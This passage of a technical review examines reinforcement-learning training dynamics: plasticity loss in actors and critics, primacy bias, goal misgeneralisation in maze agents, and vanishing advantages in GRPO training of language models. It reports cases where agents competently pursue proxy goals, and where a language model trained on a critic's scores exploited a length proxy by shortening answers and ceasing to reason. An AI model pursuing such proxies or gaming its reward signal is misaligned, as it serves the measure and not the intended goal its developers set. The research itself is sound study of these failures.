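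The collapsed actors gave the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state, because almost all the units in their last hidden layer had stopped responding and the output depended only on constant bias terms. Moalla and colleagues considered whether a collapse in entropy could explain why the policy improved less and less with each batch, since an actor can't learn from actions it doesn't try. They rejected this explanation because entropy in these runs was high. By contrast, the collapse that Grieco and colleagues observed in Slippery Ant began with a policy whose σ had become too small.

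These actors hardly changed after the collapse, but they froze because dead units can't pass gradients back, and they no longer played competently. Langosco and colleagues would call this a capability failure. Under the conjecture, a frozen actor should instead keep performing well in training and pursue the wrong goal only in unfamiliar situations.

Before the collapse, the actor's features were changing too much. *No Representation, No Trust* explains why PPO's limit on the ratio of new to old action probabilities didn't prevent this. The limit applies to each sampled state separately, but when only a few feature directions survive, an update for one state also changes the action probabilities in others. Suppose a single feature is left, with strength 1 in state *x* and 2 in state *y*. In both states, the actor gives each of two actions a probability of 0.5. PPO may raise the probability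 of an action in *x* to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2. The same weight change widens the logit gap twice as much in *y* and raises the action's probability there to 0.69, a ratio of 1.38, even if no sample came from *y*. In the Atari runs, ratios fell furthest outside the limit around the collapse.

Moalla and colleagues proposed slowing changes in the actor's features by adding a penalty for changing the inputs to its hidden units during each update. This raised the feature rank, reduced the number of dead units and eliminated the collapses in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. The penalty could have had these effects only if the actor's features were still changing.

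The researchers also tested sharing layers between the actor and critic. In Phoenix and NameThisGame, which give frequent rewards, sharing kept the feature rank low but prevented the worst collapses. In Gravitar, where rewards are rare, it made the actor worse because the critic's collapse spread to the shared features. To check whether rare rewards were responsible, the researchers randomly hid 90 per cent of the rewards in Phoenix, and sharing became harmful there too. Late in training, the critic can therefore improve or damage the actor's features, depending on how much it can learn from the rewards.

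Feature rank is also an ambiguous measure for a settled actor. A policy that needs only a few distinctions can work well with few feature directions, and Moalla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't clearly separate useful low ranks from harmful ones. Their results suggest that in Atari, low rank becomes harmful at single digits. Rank measures how varied the features are at one moment, so a stable rank doesn't show that the features have stopped changing.

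### Off-policy agents and the critic's plasticity

In the plasticity literature on off-policy agents, the critic is usually the weaker network. Off-policy algorithms, unlike PPO, store past experience and train on it repeatedly. In Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used example, the critic estimates the value Q(s, a) of actions, and the actor changes its actions to raise that estimate plus an entropy term. The actor therefore learns only through the critic. The critic learns by temporal-difference (TD) learning, which trains it partly on its own earlier predictions, so its errors can compound.

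*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) surveys this field and defines plasticity loss as the gap between a network's error on a new task after earlier training and the error a freshly initialised network reaches on the same task. For agents that learn values, the survey describes a likely chain of causes. The targets are large and keep changing, which makes the gradients large and unstable. The weights then grow, and the loss surface becomes sharper and harder to optimise. A critic has to predict such targets, while a softmax actor does not, which may be why the critic loses more plasticity.

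Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison of the actor and critic networks in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*. They studied DrQ-v2, an off-policy algorithm that learns to control simulated robots from images. DrQ-v2's encoder, the layers that process the images, learns only from the critic's loss. They measured plasticity by the fraction of active units, and trained agents with and without data augmentation, which randomly alters the input images.

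Augmentation greatly improved performance. It also kept the critic's active fraction almost as high as in a new network, while the active fractions of the encoder and actor changed in similar ways with or without it. The researchers therefore suspected that the critic was responsible. To check the encoder, they replaced it with a frozen image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. Augmentation still made a large difference, so a poor encoder could not be the main problem.

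Ma and colleagues then used plasticity injection, which freezes the current network and trains a new one on top of it, restoring the ability to learn without erasing what the agent has learned. With augmentation, injecting plasticity into either the actor or the critic had no effect. Without augmentation, comparing the two injections suggested that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main problem. They also switched augmentation on or off partway through training. A critic that had recovered its plasticity early no longer needed augmentation, but one that had not could not recover it later.

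These results differ from the conjecture in that the critic is the network that loses its ability to learn, and that the decisive period comes early. But after that period, an intact critic stays able to learn without further help, as the conjecture's second step requires.

*Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) tested 64 versions of SAC on 14 robotics tasks, with 10 random seeds each and two settings for the number of updates per environment step. It measured overestimation by comparing the critic's predictions with the returns the agent obtained. Performance was worse where critics overestimated more and where the networks showed more signs of lost plasticity, but the strength of these relationships varied greatly between tasks.

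General methods, such as normalising the activity of each layer or periodically resetting the networks, worked better than methods designed specifically for critics. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the techniques designed to reduce it. *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found layer normalisation uniquely beneficial for critics, and found that very large critics keep their plasticity better when only some of their connections are active and the active set keeps changing.

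In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added random noise to the observations and actions of SAC agents in three simulated robot tasks. This is relevant to the conjecture because randomness can leave the critic something to learn late in training. They tested the critic's plasticity at intervals by training it to fit its current predictions plus random offsets and recording the fraction of the error it removed in a fixed number of steps.

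On the two harder tasks, noise sped up the loss of plasticity, most strongly very early in training. On a four-legged running task with strong observation noise, the standard critic's estimates diverged, and the agent did not recover. On the easiest task, noise instead left the critics more plastic on average. Randomness can therefore give a critic more to learn but also make it less able to learn.

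Bordne and Biedenkapp plot the critic's plasticity and cite Ma and colleagues and Nauman and colleagues for the claim that the critic matters more, so they add no independent evidence on which network is affected more. The claim therefore rests mainly on off-policy agents, in which the actor depends entirely on the critic's estimates of individual actions. In PPO the critic supplies only a baseline, and Moalla and colleagues found that actors collapsed while the critic's rank was still high.

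### Comparing checkpoints of the same run

*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints of a critic from one training run, which can show whether the critic was still improving. The critic was trained with PPO alongside a language model (the actor) on mathematics problems. The actor and critic were separate networks that started from the same model of about 4 billion parameters. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the critic was learning the probability that an answer would be correct.

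Nine copies of the critic, saved between steps 100 and 900, each scored answers from ten different stages of the actor's training. Without this cross-comparison, a critic could seem to improve merely because the actor's answers had become easier to judge. The main measure, AUC, is the chance that the critic scores a correct answer higher than a wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

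| Critic | Answers from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Step 200 | Early actor | 0.91 |
| Step 800 | Early actor | 0.94 |
| Step 800 | Late actor | 0.96 |

The first two rows use the same answers, so the improvement comes from the critic. AUC averaged over all ten stages of the actor rose from 0.913 for the first critic to 0.965 for the last. Among answers to the same problem, it rose from 0.765 to 0.842.

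The actor was improving much more slowly by then. Its average score on four benchmarks was 35.5 per cent before reinforcement learning and 40.0 per cent at step 700, and another 300 steps with the true reward raised it to 41.8 per cent. Its entropy fell from 0.32 to 0.25 over those 300 steps. This is the best available evidence that a critic can keep learning after its actor has largely stopped improving. But the critic's learning rate in that last stage was ten times the actor's, so some of the difference results from a design choice. Li and colleagues measured the critic's predictions and the actor's performance, but not how the features of either network changed.

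The improved critic had also learned to use answer length as a proxy for reward. Among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, it gave longer answers lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43. Long answers are more often wrong, so length helps to predict the reward, but the reward does not measure length. When Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward for further training, the model shortened its answers by 73 per cent within 100 steps and stopped reasoning. An actor trained on the true reward had not done this. According to the conjecture, the early proxy should persist in the actor while the critic refines, but here the critic had a strong proxy of its own even after hundreds of steps of improvement.

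The scale of the critic's scores also drifted. The threshold that best separated right from wrong answers ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across the nine checkpoints, even though the scores should be probabilities. A critic can therefore become better at ranking outcomes while its absolute scores remain unreliable.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) provides evidence about the actor by comparing language models tuned by reinforcement learning and by supervised learning. It ranks the features inside each model at successive checkpoints and tracks the top 50. In the supervised model, some features stayed in the top 50 throughout, and later training mostly adjusted their relative importance. In the model tuned by reinforcement learning, many features entered or left the top 50 between neighbouring checkpoints.

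A language model tuned in this way is itself the actor, so the result is the opposite of what the conjecture's third step predicts. But constant turnover does not necessarily mean better features, because noisy advantages would also make an actor's features drift. Closely ranked features can also swap places after small updates, so a count of entries and exits may overstate how much the model has changed.

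A comparison of features across checkpoints also depends on the inputs. Moalla and colleagues calculated feature rank from the experience of the current policy, so a change in behaviour can alter the rank even if the features stay the same. In the corridor, an actor that still goes both ways from cell 4 passes through cells 3 to 6, but once it goes right with probability 0.999, it almost never reaches cell 3. The rank of its features over the visited cells can therefore fall from four to three. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, avoids this problem for the critic by calculating feature rank from 1,024 stored state-action pairs. Using the same stored states for every checkpoint of both networks would make their changes comparable.

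Freezing a network's early layers partway through training tests whether it still needs to change its features. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) applies this test to critics that learn from a fixed dataset, and continues training the remaining layers. The performance of ordinary critics collapsed, including those with a transformer architecture. Flow-matching critics, which build up their prediction over several small steps, were more stable. The ordinary critics evidently still depended on changes in their early layers, even though the data had stayed the same. An actor whose features had already settled should maintain its performance under the same test.

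## Experiments on whether goals learned first persist

To find out which goal an agent pursues, researchers change the order or mix of its training and then test it where the candidate goals lead to different behaviour, because measuring the network's features can't reveal the goal. These experiments show that early training often affects what an agent pursues later, but most of the results can be explained without vanishing advantages.

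### Two goals in sequence

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* studies PPO agents trained to walk to an object in a small maze. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other move. The object was black, red or blue and had the shape of a cross, a plus, a diamond or a ring. Twelve agents trained on one object each for 3 million steps. Copies of these agents then trained for another 3 million steps on a red or black object, which gave 96 agents with two training stages.

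To test an agent, they placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one, if either, it reached first within 200 steps. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that these agents had never seen.

The researchers summarised each agent's choices with Elo scores, the rating system of competitive chess. Each object has a score V, and the probability that the agent prefers object A to object B is

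P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

An object that scores 400 points above another has ten-to-one odds of being chosen over it. Reaching neither object is treated as a third option with a score of 0, so the agent tends to ignore objects with negative scores. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check for such cycles, the researchers fitted scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions matched the favoured object 89.7 per cent of the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent. The score of a feature, such as red, is the average score of all objects that have it.

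Among agents with one training stage, shape usually affected the choice more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

Agents trained in two stages kept values from the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. An agent trained only on the red cross did not strongly prefer blue objects or diamonds. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents whose first goal had a different feature.

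The order of training could change an agent's final preferences considerably when the two goals shared a feature, but the researchers found no strong effect of order when they did not. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more strongly, but valued the cross shape much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. The cross shape often scored much lower when it was introduced in the second stage than when it was present from the start.

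Vanishing advantages could produce this pattern. An agent that already walks confidently to red objects succeeds as soon as the red cross appears, so its advantages are small and it learns little about crosses, whereas an agent that has only seen blue diamonds fails at first and gets large advantages. The reward curves fit this account. Reward often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but in some runs it did not drop, because the new goal had a feature that the agent already pursued.

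But any learner that stops changing once it succeeds would show the same pattern, as the classifiers with starved features did. The persistence of the blue and diamond goals is even easier to explain. The second-stage mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds, so the agent never received evidence against pursuing them.

The researchers reported reward curves, but not policy entropy or the critics' predictions. Their entropy bonus of 0.01 was too small to prevent nearly deterministic policies. Five moves from the goal, a step in the wrong direction lowers the return by about 0.24, and at that difference the bonus allows a logit gap of about 24. The actors may therefore have become almost deterministic in the training mazes, but the published results aren't enough to confirm it. They are also not enough to show a gap between actor and critic, because the two shared every layer except their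 outputs. The researchers trained each agent with only one random seed, although they argue that the many similar pipelines partly make up for this.

### Latent policy gradients

The same researchers built a small model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. They call the method latent policy gradients because it applies policy gradient steps to a few hidden (latent) numbers instead of a network's 4.8 million weights.

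The model has ten latent numbers, *w*, one for each colour and shape. The vector φ describes an object, with a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape. A matrix S, called the saliency matrix, sets how quickly each feature gains value and how far training on one feature affects another. The value of an object is v = φ · Sw. If the object is alone in the maze, the model's agent reaches it with probability

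p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ).

In each stage the model takes 100 gradient steps on the objective J = p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the two outcomes and τ is the strength of the entropy bonus. The second stage starts from the numbers that the first one produced. The gradient is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ.

The model therefore does contain a saturation effect, the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of reaching an object. The same factor appears in the two-action softmax policy. But the effect is weak at the fitted settings. Learning ends when the first factor reaches zero, at v = 1/τ. The researchers fitted τ to the off-distribution tests and got 0.698, so v stops at 1.43 and p at 0.81. There, p(1 − p) is 0.16, compared with a maximum of 0.25. Because this p describes reaching an object in those tests, the actor's individual moves in training could still have been nearly deterministic.

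The factor p(1 − p) also has no effect on where the learning ends. If *w*₀ and *v*₀ are the latent numbers and the goal's value at the start of a stage, the numbers at the end are

w = w₀ + [(1/τ − v₀) / |Sᵀφ|²] · Sᵀφ.

Each stage adds just enough value to bring its goal up to 1/τ, and divides the addition between the goal's colour and shape according to their saliency. With the researchers' fitted parameters, this formula gives the following feature values:

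| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | −1.05 | −0.75 | −0.19 | 1.63 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.66 | 0.51 | −0.12 | 1.55 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | −1.07 | 0.71 | 1.15 | 0.28 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | −1.12 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 1.30 |

The model reproduces the main findings with almost no saturation. Training on the red cross hardly changes the values of blue and diamond, because the gradient points mostly along red and cross. An agent trained first on the blue diamond and then on the red cross chooses the red cross over the blue diamond only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for an agent trained on the red cross alone.

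In the third row of the table, red is already worth 0.67 when the cross appears, so less value remains to be learned for the goal, and part of that goes to red. The cross ends at 0.28 instead of 1.63. Psychologists call this effect blocking. An animal that already expects food when a light comes on learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. The researchers note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which predicts blocking.

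To find out how much the training history matters, the researchers compared their model with one that does not use the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage. They fitted the models to 298 agents, including 190 whose mazes also contained an object that gave no reward. The loss measures how far the predicted outcomes are from the observed ones, and is 0 for a perfect prediction.

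| Model | Loss on held-out pipelines | Loss on two-stage pipelines after fitting only single-stage ones |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Order of stages ignored | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Only the last stage counts | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage makes the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages hardly changes them, and on held-out pipelines that difference is smaller than the standard error. The researchers conclude that order effects are real but account for a small part of the variation. This matters for the conjecture because a freeze late in training should favour whatever came first. Most of the persistence in these agents comes from values accumulating over both stages.

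A stricter test would put the old goal in the new mazes as an object that gives no reward, so that the agent has a reason to abandon it. In the model, the gradient then has a term that lowers the old goal's value, but the whole gradient is multiplied by the probability of reaching the new goal. An agent that almost always walks to its old goal would therefore unlearn it slowly, which is the kind of persistence the conjecture describes. The researchers analyzed persistence only in agents trained without such objects.

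### Heavy early training and resets

In earlier work, *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that agents tend to overfit their initial experiences, which can harm the rest of training. They call this primacy bias, after the psychological term for people's tendency to give too much weight to what they learned first.

Their most extreme experiment trained SAC, which learns from a replay buffer of past experience, to make a simulated four-legged robot run. The researchers let the agent collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then resumed ordinary training with one update per step. After almost a million new steps, the agent had still not recovered.

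In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialised agent, which improved quickly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had collected adequate experience but could not learn from it.

The proposed remedy is to reinitialise part of the agent at intervals and keep the replay buffer. Which networks Nikishin and colleagues reset depended on the algorithm:

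| Algorithm and tasks | What they reset | Interval in steps | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of the Q-network's 5 layers | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, robot control from state readings | Actor and critics entirely | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, robot control from images | Last 3 of 7 layers in actor and critics | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

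Each score is an average over the middle half of the results, and is the best the researchers obtained across several training settings. The Atari and robot scores use different scales. Performance dropped after each reset but usually recovered quickly, because the agent could relearn from the experience stored in its buffer. Emptying the buffer as well was very harmful.

The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per step. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. Data reuse may explain this, because the earliest experience stays in the buffer longest, so an agent that trains heavily on its buffer trains on that experience most often.

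Vanishing advantages are a poor explanation here. Resets helped even SPR, which has no actor and chooses actions using its learned action values. The actors in SAC and DrQ learn only through their critics. In DrQ, resetting only the critic mattered slightly more than resetting only the actor. The researchers suggest this is because DrQ's encoder, like DrQ-v2's, learns only from the critic's loss. In one task with rare rewards, DrQ's critic learned nothing useful even though about 2 per cent of its stored trajectories reached the goal, so more exploration would not have fixed the problem.

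The experiments also measured only return on the training task. An agent that never learns to run is an example of a capability failure, not of an early goal persisting.

Later researchers, including Ma and colleagues and Nauman and colleagues, have mostly studied the problem as a loss of plasticity. Resetting the whole actor restores its plasticity but also makes its actions random again. Resetting only σ, as Grieco and colleagues did, leaves the other weights as they were. An experiment that resets an actor late in training therefore can't separate the effects of restored plasticity and restored exploration unless it also tests each on its own.

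### Rare levels that separate the goals

Changing the mix of training situations tests whether a proxy goal persists for a different reason, which is that the situations that would correct it may be too rare to matter. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly on the intended goal. Suppose that a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and that returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α in average return. If α is no larger than ε and training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, training can produce this policy.

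The remedy is to choose levels by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the agent's return. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has no regret when the coin is at the right-hand wall and a regret of 0.81 when it is in cell 1. Suppose the coin is in cell 1 in one level out of a thousand. After the training system has sampled 256,000 levels, in 1,000 batches of 256, about 256 levels have the coin there. If the system keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest regret, these make up about 6 per cent of its collection, sixty times their natural share, and it replays levels with high regret more often. As the agent learns to turn left, the regret in these levels falls and they lose their priority.

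The paper proves that this approach works in the ideal case. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return is within ε of the best for any mixture of the levels.

The researchers tested the idea with PPO in three maze games in which a mouse collects rewards. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the proxy goal is to reach the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, so the proxy is to reach the dish. In the third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, and an agent trained where keys are scarce may collect more keys than it can use. The researchers varied, from 0.001 to 10 per cent, the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. They compared ordinary random sampling with two regret-based methods: robust prioritized level replay, which replays only levels it has sampled, and ACCEL, which also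 makes altered copies of them.

| Game | Share at which random sampling taught the intended goal | Results with selection by regret |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All methods succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Succeeded at shares where random sampling failed |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at 0.001% with exact regret, but did worse than random sampling with estimated regret |

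When random sampling failed, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and competently pursued the proxy on levels that distinguished it from the intended goal, so they had the ability but the wrong goal. The paper cites Langosco and colleagues' finding that 2 per cent of such levels was enough in CoinRun.

When ACCEL used exact regret, which the researchers computed by solving each maze, agents learned the intended goal in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. At a share of zero, they learned it only if ACCEL's alterations could create such levels.

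Without an exact solution, the methods estimated regret by comparing the agent's current return in a level with its highest past return there. This estimate can be too low when the actor is near-deterministic. In the corridor with the coin in cell 1, such an actor almost never finds the coin. Its highest past return is zero, so the estimated regret is also zero and there appears to be nothing left to learn in the level. The researchers give a similar reason for ACCEL's failure with keys and chests, where an agent is unlikely to get a high return in a distinguishing level by chance.

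Longer training suggests that the rarity of distinguishing levels might be enough to explain why the proxies persisted under random sampling. In the game with the dish, random sampling succeeded after 200 million steps when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, which gave the agents about 2 million steps in such levels. At 0.1 per cent, the agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish as training continued towards 1.5 billion steps, about 1.5 million of them in distinguishing levels. At lower shares, they still did much worse than most of the regret-based methods after 1.5 billion steps. These results are roughly what we would expect if only the total amount of relevant experience counted. If saturation had greatly slowed later learning, the agents at 0.1 per cent should have needed many times more of this experience than those at 1 per cent. But the shares were a factor of ten apart, so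 the comparison is too coarse to rule out a moderate slowdown.

The success of selection by regret also suggests that the actors were not too deterministic to learn. Selection increases visits to distinguishing levels but not the probability of the right moves there, so the actors must still have tried those moves reasonably often. However, the methods were applied from the start of training, before the actors could settle on the proxy. The study did not test switching to selection by regret after agents had settled under random sampling, and it reported returns and level shares but not entropy.

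How the observations represented the proxy also mattered. In the main experiments, the agent's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When the input showed the dish only once, even random sampling became fairly resistant to the proxy at small shares of distinguishing levels, and each added copy of the dish tended to make it more vulnerable. We would expect this from the two-feature actor. The regret-based methods performed about equally well regardless of the number of copies.

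## Vanishing advantages in language-model training

The maze experiments on early goals did not record how certain the actors became. Developers of language models often log this, along with how often the training signal is exactly zero, so their logs show whether a settled policy stops getting informative gradients at scale, which is the conjecture's first step. Most of these systems train without a critic, so their logs can't test the later steps.

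### Why equal rewards give no gradient

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, often eight, and the program gives each a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, usually divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages. It limits the probability ratio in the same way as PPO.

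Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) derive this method from the policy gradient theorem in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The group mean replaces the critic because both estimate the value of the prompt, which is the probability *p* that the current model answers it correctly. The reward arrives only at the end, so every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage.

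If five of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 3/8 and each wrong one −5/8, before the division. If all eight are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is exactly zero. The same happens if all eight are wrong. The chance of a group with equal rewards is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of a right answer | Group of 4 | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
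| 0.9 (or 0.1) | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 (or 0.01) | 96% | 92% | 85% |
| 0.999 (or 0.001) | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |

At p = 0.99, a group needs 69 answers to have an even chance of containing both right and wrong ones.

Right and wrong answers correspond to the two actions in the softmax example, with a reward difference of 1. The true advantage of a right answer is 1 − p, and the average gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). Without dividing by the standard deviation, the GRPO gradient averaged over groups of eight is seven-eighths of the exact policy gradient. Groups with equal rewards therefore don't weaken the average gradient much beyond what the softmax already does, but they make it noisier because it comes from fewer groups.

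Dividing the advantages by the group's standard deviation makes the nonzero ones larger. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) shows that with n₊ right and n₋ wrong answers, each right answer gets an advantage of √(n₋/n₊) and each wrong one −√(n₊/n₋). In a group with seven right answers and one wrong, these are 0.38 and −2.65, so the wrong answer accounts for half of the total absolute advantage. At p = 0.99, about 7 per cent of groups of eight have exactly one wrong answer. In the 92 per cent with none, every advantage is still zero.

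### Equal groups in training logs

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, analysed the log of an ordinary GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of 16,882 training steps, 58.8 per cent had no variation in reward. The share rose from 53.6 per cent early in the run to 61.0 per cent in the middle and 61.8 per cent late. If all the problems were equally hard for the model, a success rate of either 94 or 6 per cent would produce the overall figure, but a mixture of very easy and very hard problems could also produce it.

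Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* that a mixture of easy and hard problems produces more groups with equal rewards than its average difficulty suggests, because the chance of such a group is a convex function of *p*. (They use "gradient starvation" for groups with equal rewards, not for the competition between features described earlier.) Their model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 32.5 per cent of its training problems correctly on average. If the problems had all been equally hard, groups of two would have had equal rewards 56 per cent of the time, but the measured rate was 90 per cent. The model never solved 57.5 per cent of the problems and always solved 22.5 per cent.

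In one run with groups of four answers on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, 69 per cent of the 800 logged groups had equal rewards. Every answer was wrong in 54.75 per cent of all groups and right in 14.5 per cent. The share of groups with equal rewards was often above 75 per cent early in training, before the model improved, the reverse of the trend Yu and colleagues found.

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 500 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty, again with groups of eight. Between 28 and 45 per cent of groups had equal rewards, and the largest model had the fewest such groups. Across 245 combinations of model size, problem difficulty and group size, the share of equal-reward groups in the first 100 steps had a correlation of −0.785 with final accuracy on MATH.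 But a weak model on hard problems would produce many all-wrong groups and finish with low accuracy even if the equal-reward groups did no harm. The share of these groups is therefore a useful warning sign, but the correlation doesn't show how much of the poor performance they cause.

### All-correct and all-wrong groups

The gradient is zero whether all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, but only the first case resembles the settled actor of the conjecture. When all eight are right, little reward is left to gain on that prompt, whereas a model that gets all eight wrong has much to learn but no successful answer to learn from.

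A model can write eight quite different wrong solutions, so an all-wrong group doesn't require a near-deterministic policy. The same ambiguity arises in the long chains with a reward only at the end, where the gradient vanishes because the agent rarely reaches the reward. In the run that Nie and colleagues logged, nearly four-fifths of the groups with equal rewards were all wrong, so most of the lost signal came from failure. Yu and colleagues did not report the split, so the rise in their log could come from problems the model had mastered or problems it had stopped solving.

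In an all-correct group, equal rewards can hide the difference between a proxy and the intended goal. Wang and colleagues point out that GRPO gives a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question the same advantage as a reasoned answer. Even in mathematics, they count 56 per cent of MATH problems as having answers from small sets, such as whole numbers between −100 and 100. If all eight answers are right, some by reasoning and some by a shortcut, the reward does not favour reasoning, just as nothing in the corridor favoured the coin over the wall. A larger advantage would not help, since it would reinforce reasoning and shortcuts equally.

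In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested whether a model that is already too certain learns less from GRPO. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems, saved copies after 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data, and trained each copy with GRPO for 400 steps, using groups of eight. They repeated this with three random seeds, and did the same with a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

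| Model and passes before GRPO | Entropy before GRPO | Single-answer success before GRPO | Best chance of success in 10 tries during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| Qwen, 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek, 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| DeepSeek, 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

The Qwen copy that looked best before GRPO did worst during it. The DeepSeek copies did about as well as one another, even though their entropy also fell by half. Aphale and Liu attribute the difference to the success rate, *p*. With groups of eight, most groups have equal rewards once *p* falls below 0.083, and the DeepSeek copies started at more than four times that level. By step 200, the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen copy's success rate on the test problems had fallen to 2 per cent. At that rate, all eight answers would be wrong in about 85 per cent of groups.

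A vanishing gradient explains why this copy didn't recover, but not why its success rate fell from 8.5 to 2 per cent between steps 50 and 200, since a model without a gradient should stay the same. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover optimiser momentum and weight decay reduced its ability, but they did not test this. The entropy figures also come from the prompts alone, so they are only a rough measure of how varied the answers were. In a fuller test with 128 answers to each of 40 problems, every Qwen copy did worse after GRPO than before, by 2 to 15 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that heavy fine-tuning can make a model a poor starting point for GRPO, but it is weaker evidence that low entropy was the reason.

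### Repairing or discarding equal groups

The simplest fix replaces the group's mean with a fixed reference. Nie and colleagues give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the other answers in the group. When every answer in the group is wrong, the update lowers the probability of the answers the model has just tried. They prove that, on average, this increases the chance that at least one of the next G answers is right.

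He, Sun and colleagues instead add imaginary rewards to the group before they calculate its mean and standard deviation. An all-wrong group gets a few positive rewards of up to 0.1, and an all-correct group gets rewards below 1. These rewards have no answer text attached, so they contribute no gradient of their own and only shift the baseline. With eight real answers and six imaginary rewards, each real answer gets an advantage of −0.73 in an all-wrong group and +0.73 in an all-correct group. The method therefore does almost the same as the fixed reference in these groups.

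Other methods leave equal groups out. The simplest drops them, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates more answers to replace them with mixed groups. The table compares the results, where "ordinary" means GRPO with the group mean:

| Repair | Model and test | Ordinary | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, groups of 4 | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| Fixed reference, groups of 8 | Qwen3.5-9B, GSM8K | 81.7% | 85.8% |
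| Imaginary rewards, all-wrong groups only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| Imaginary rewards, all-correct groups only | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| Imaginary rewards, both | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 58.6% | 67.2% |
| Dropping equal groups | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 65.0% | 67.1% |
| Replacing equal groups (1.8 times the cost) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 65.0% | 68.3% |
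| Imaginary rewards, both | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 65.0% | 74.1% |

Repairing only the all-wrong groups gained about twice as much as repairing only the all-correct ones, which fits the view that less is left to learn from success. The gain from all-correct groups was 2.2 points, not much larger than the spread of about 1.5 points between the five seeds.

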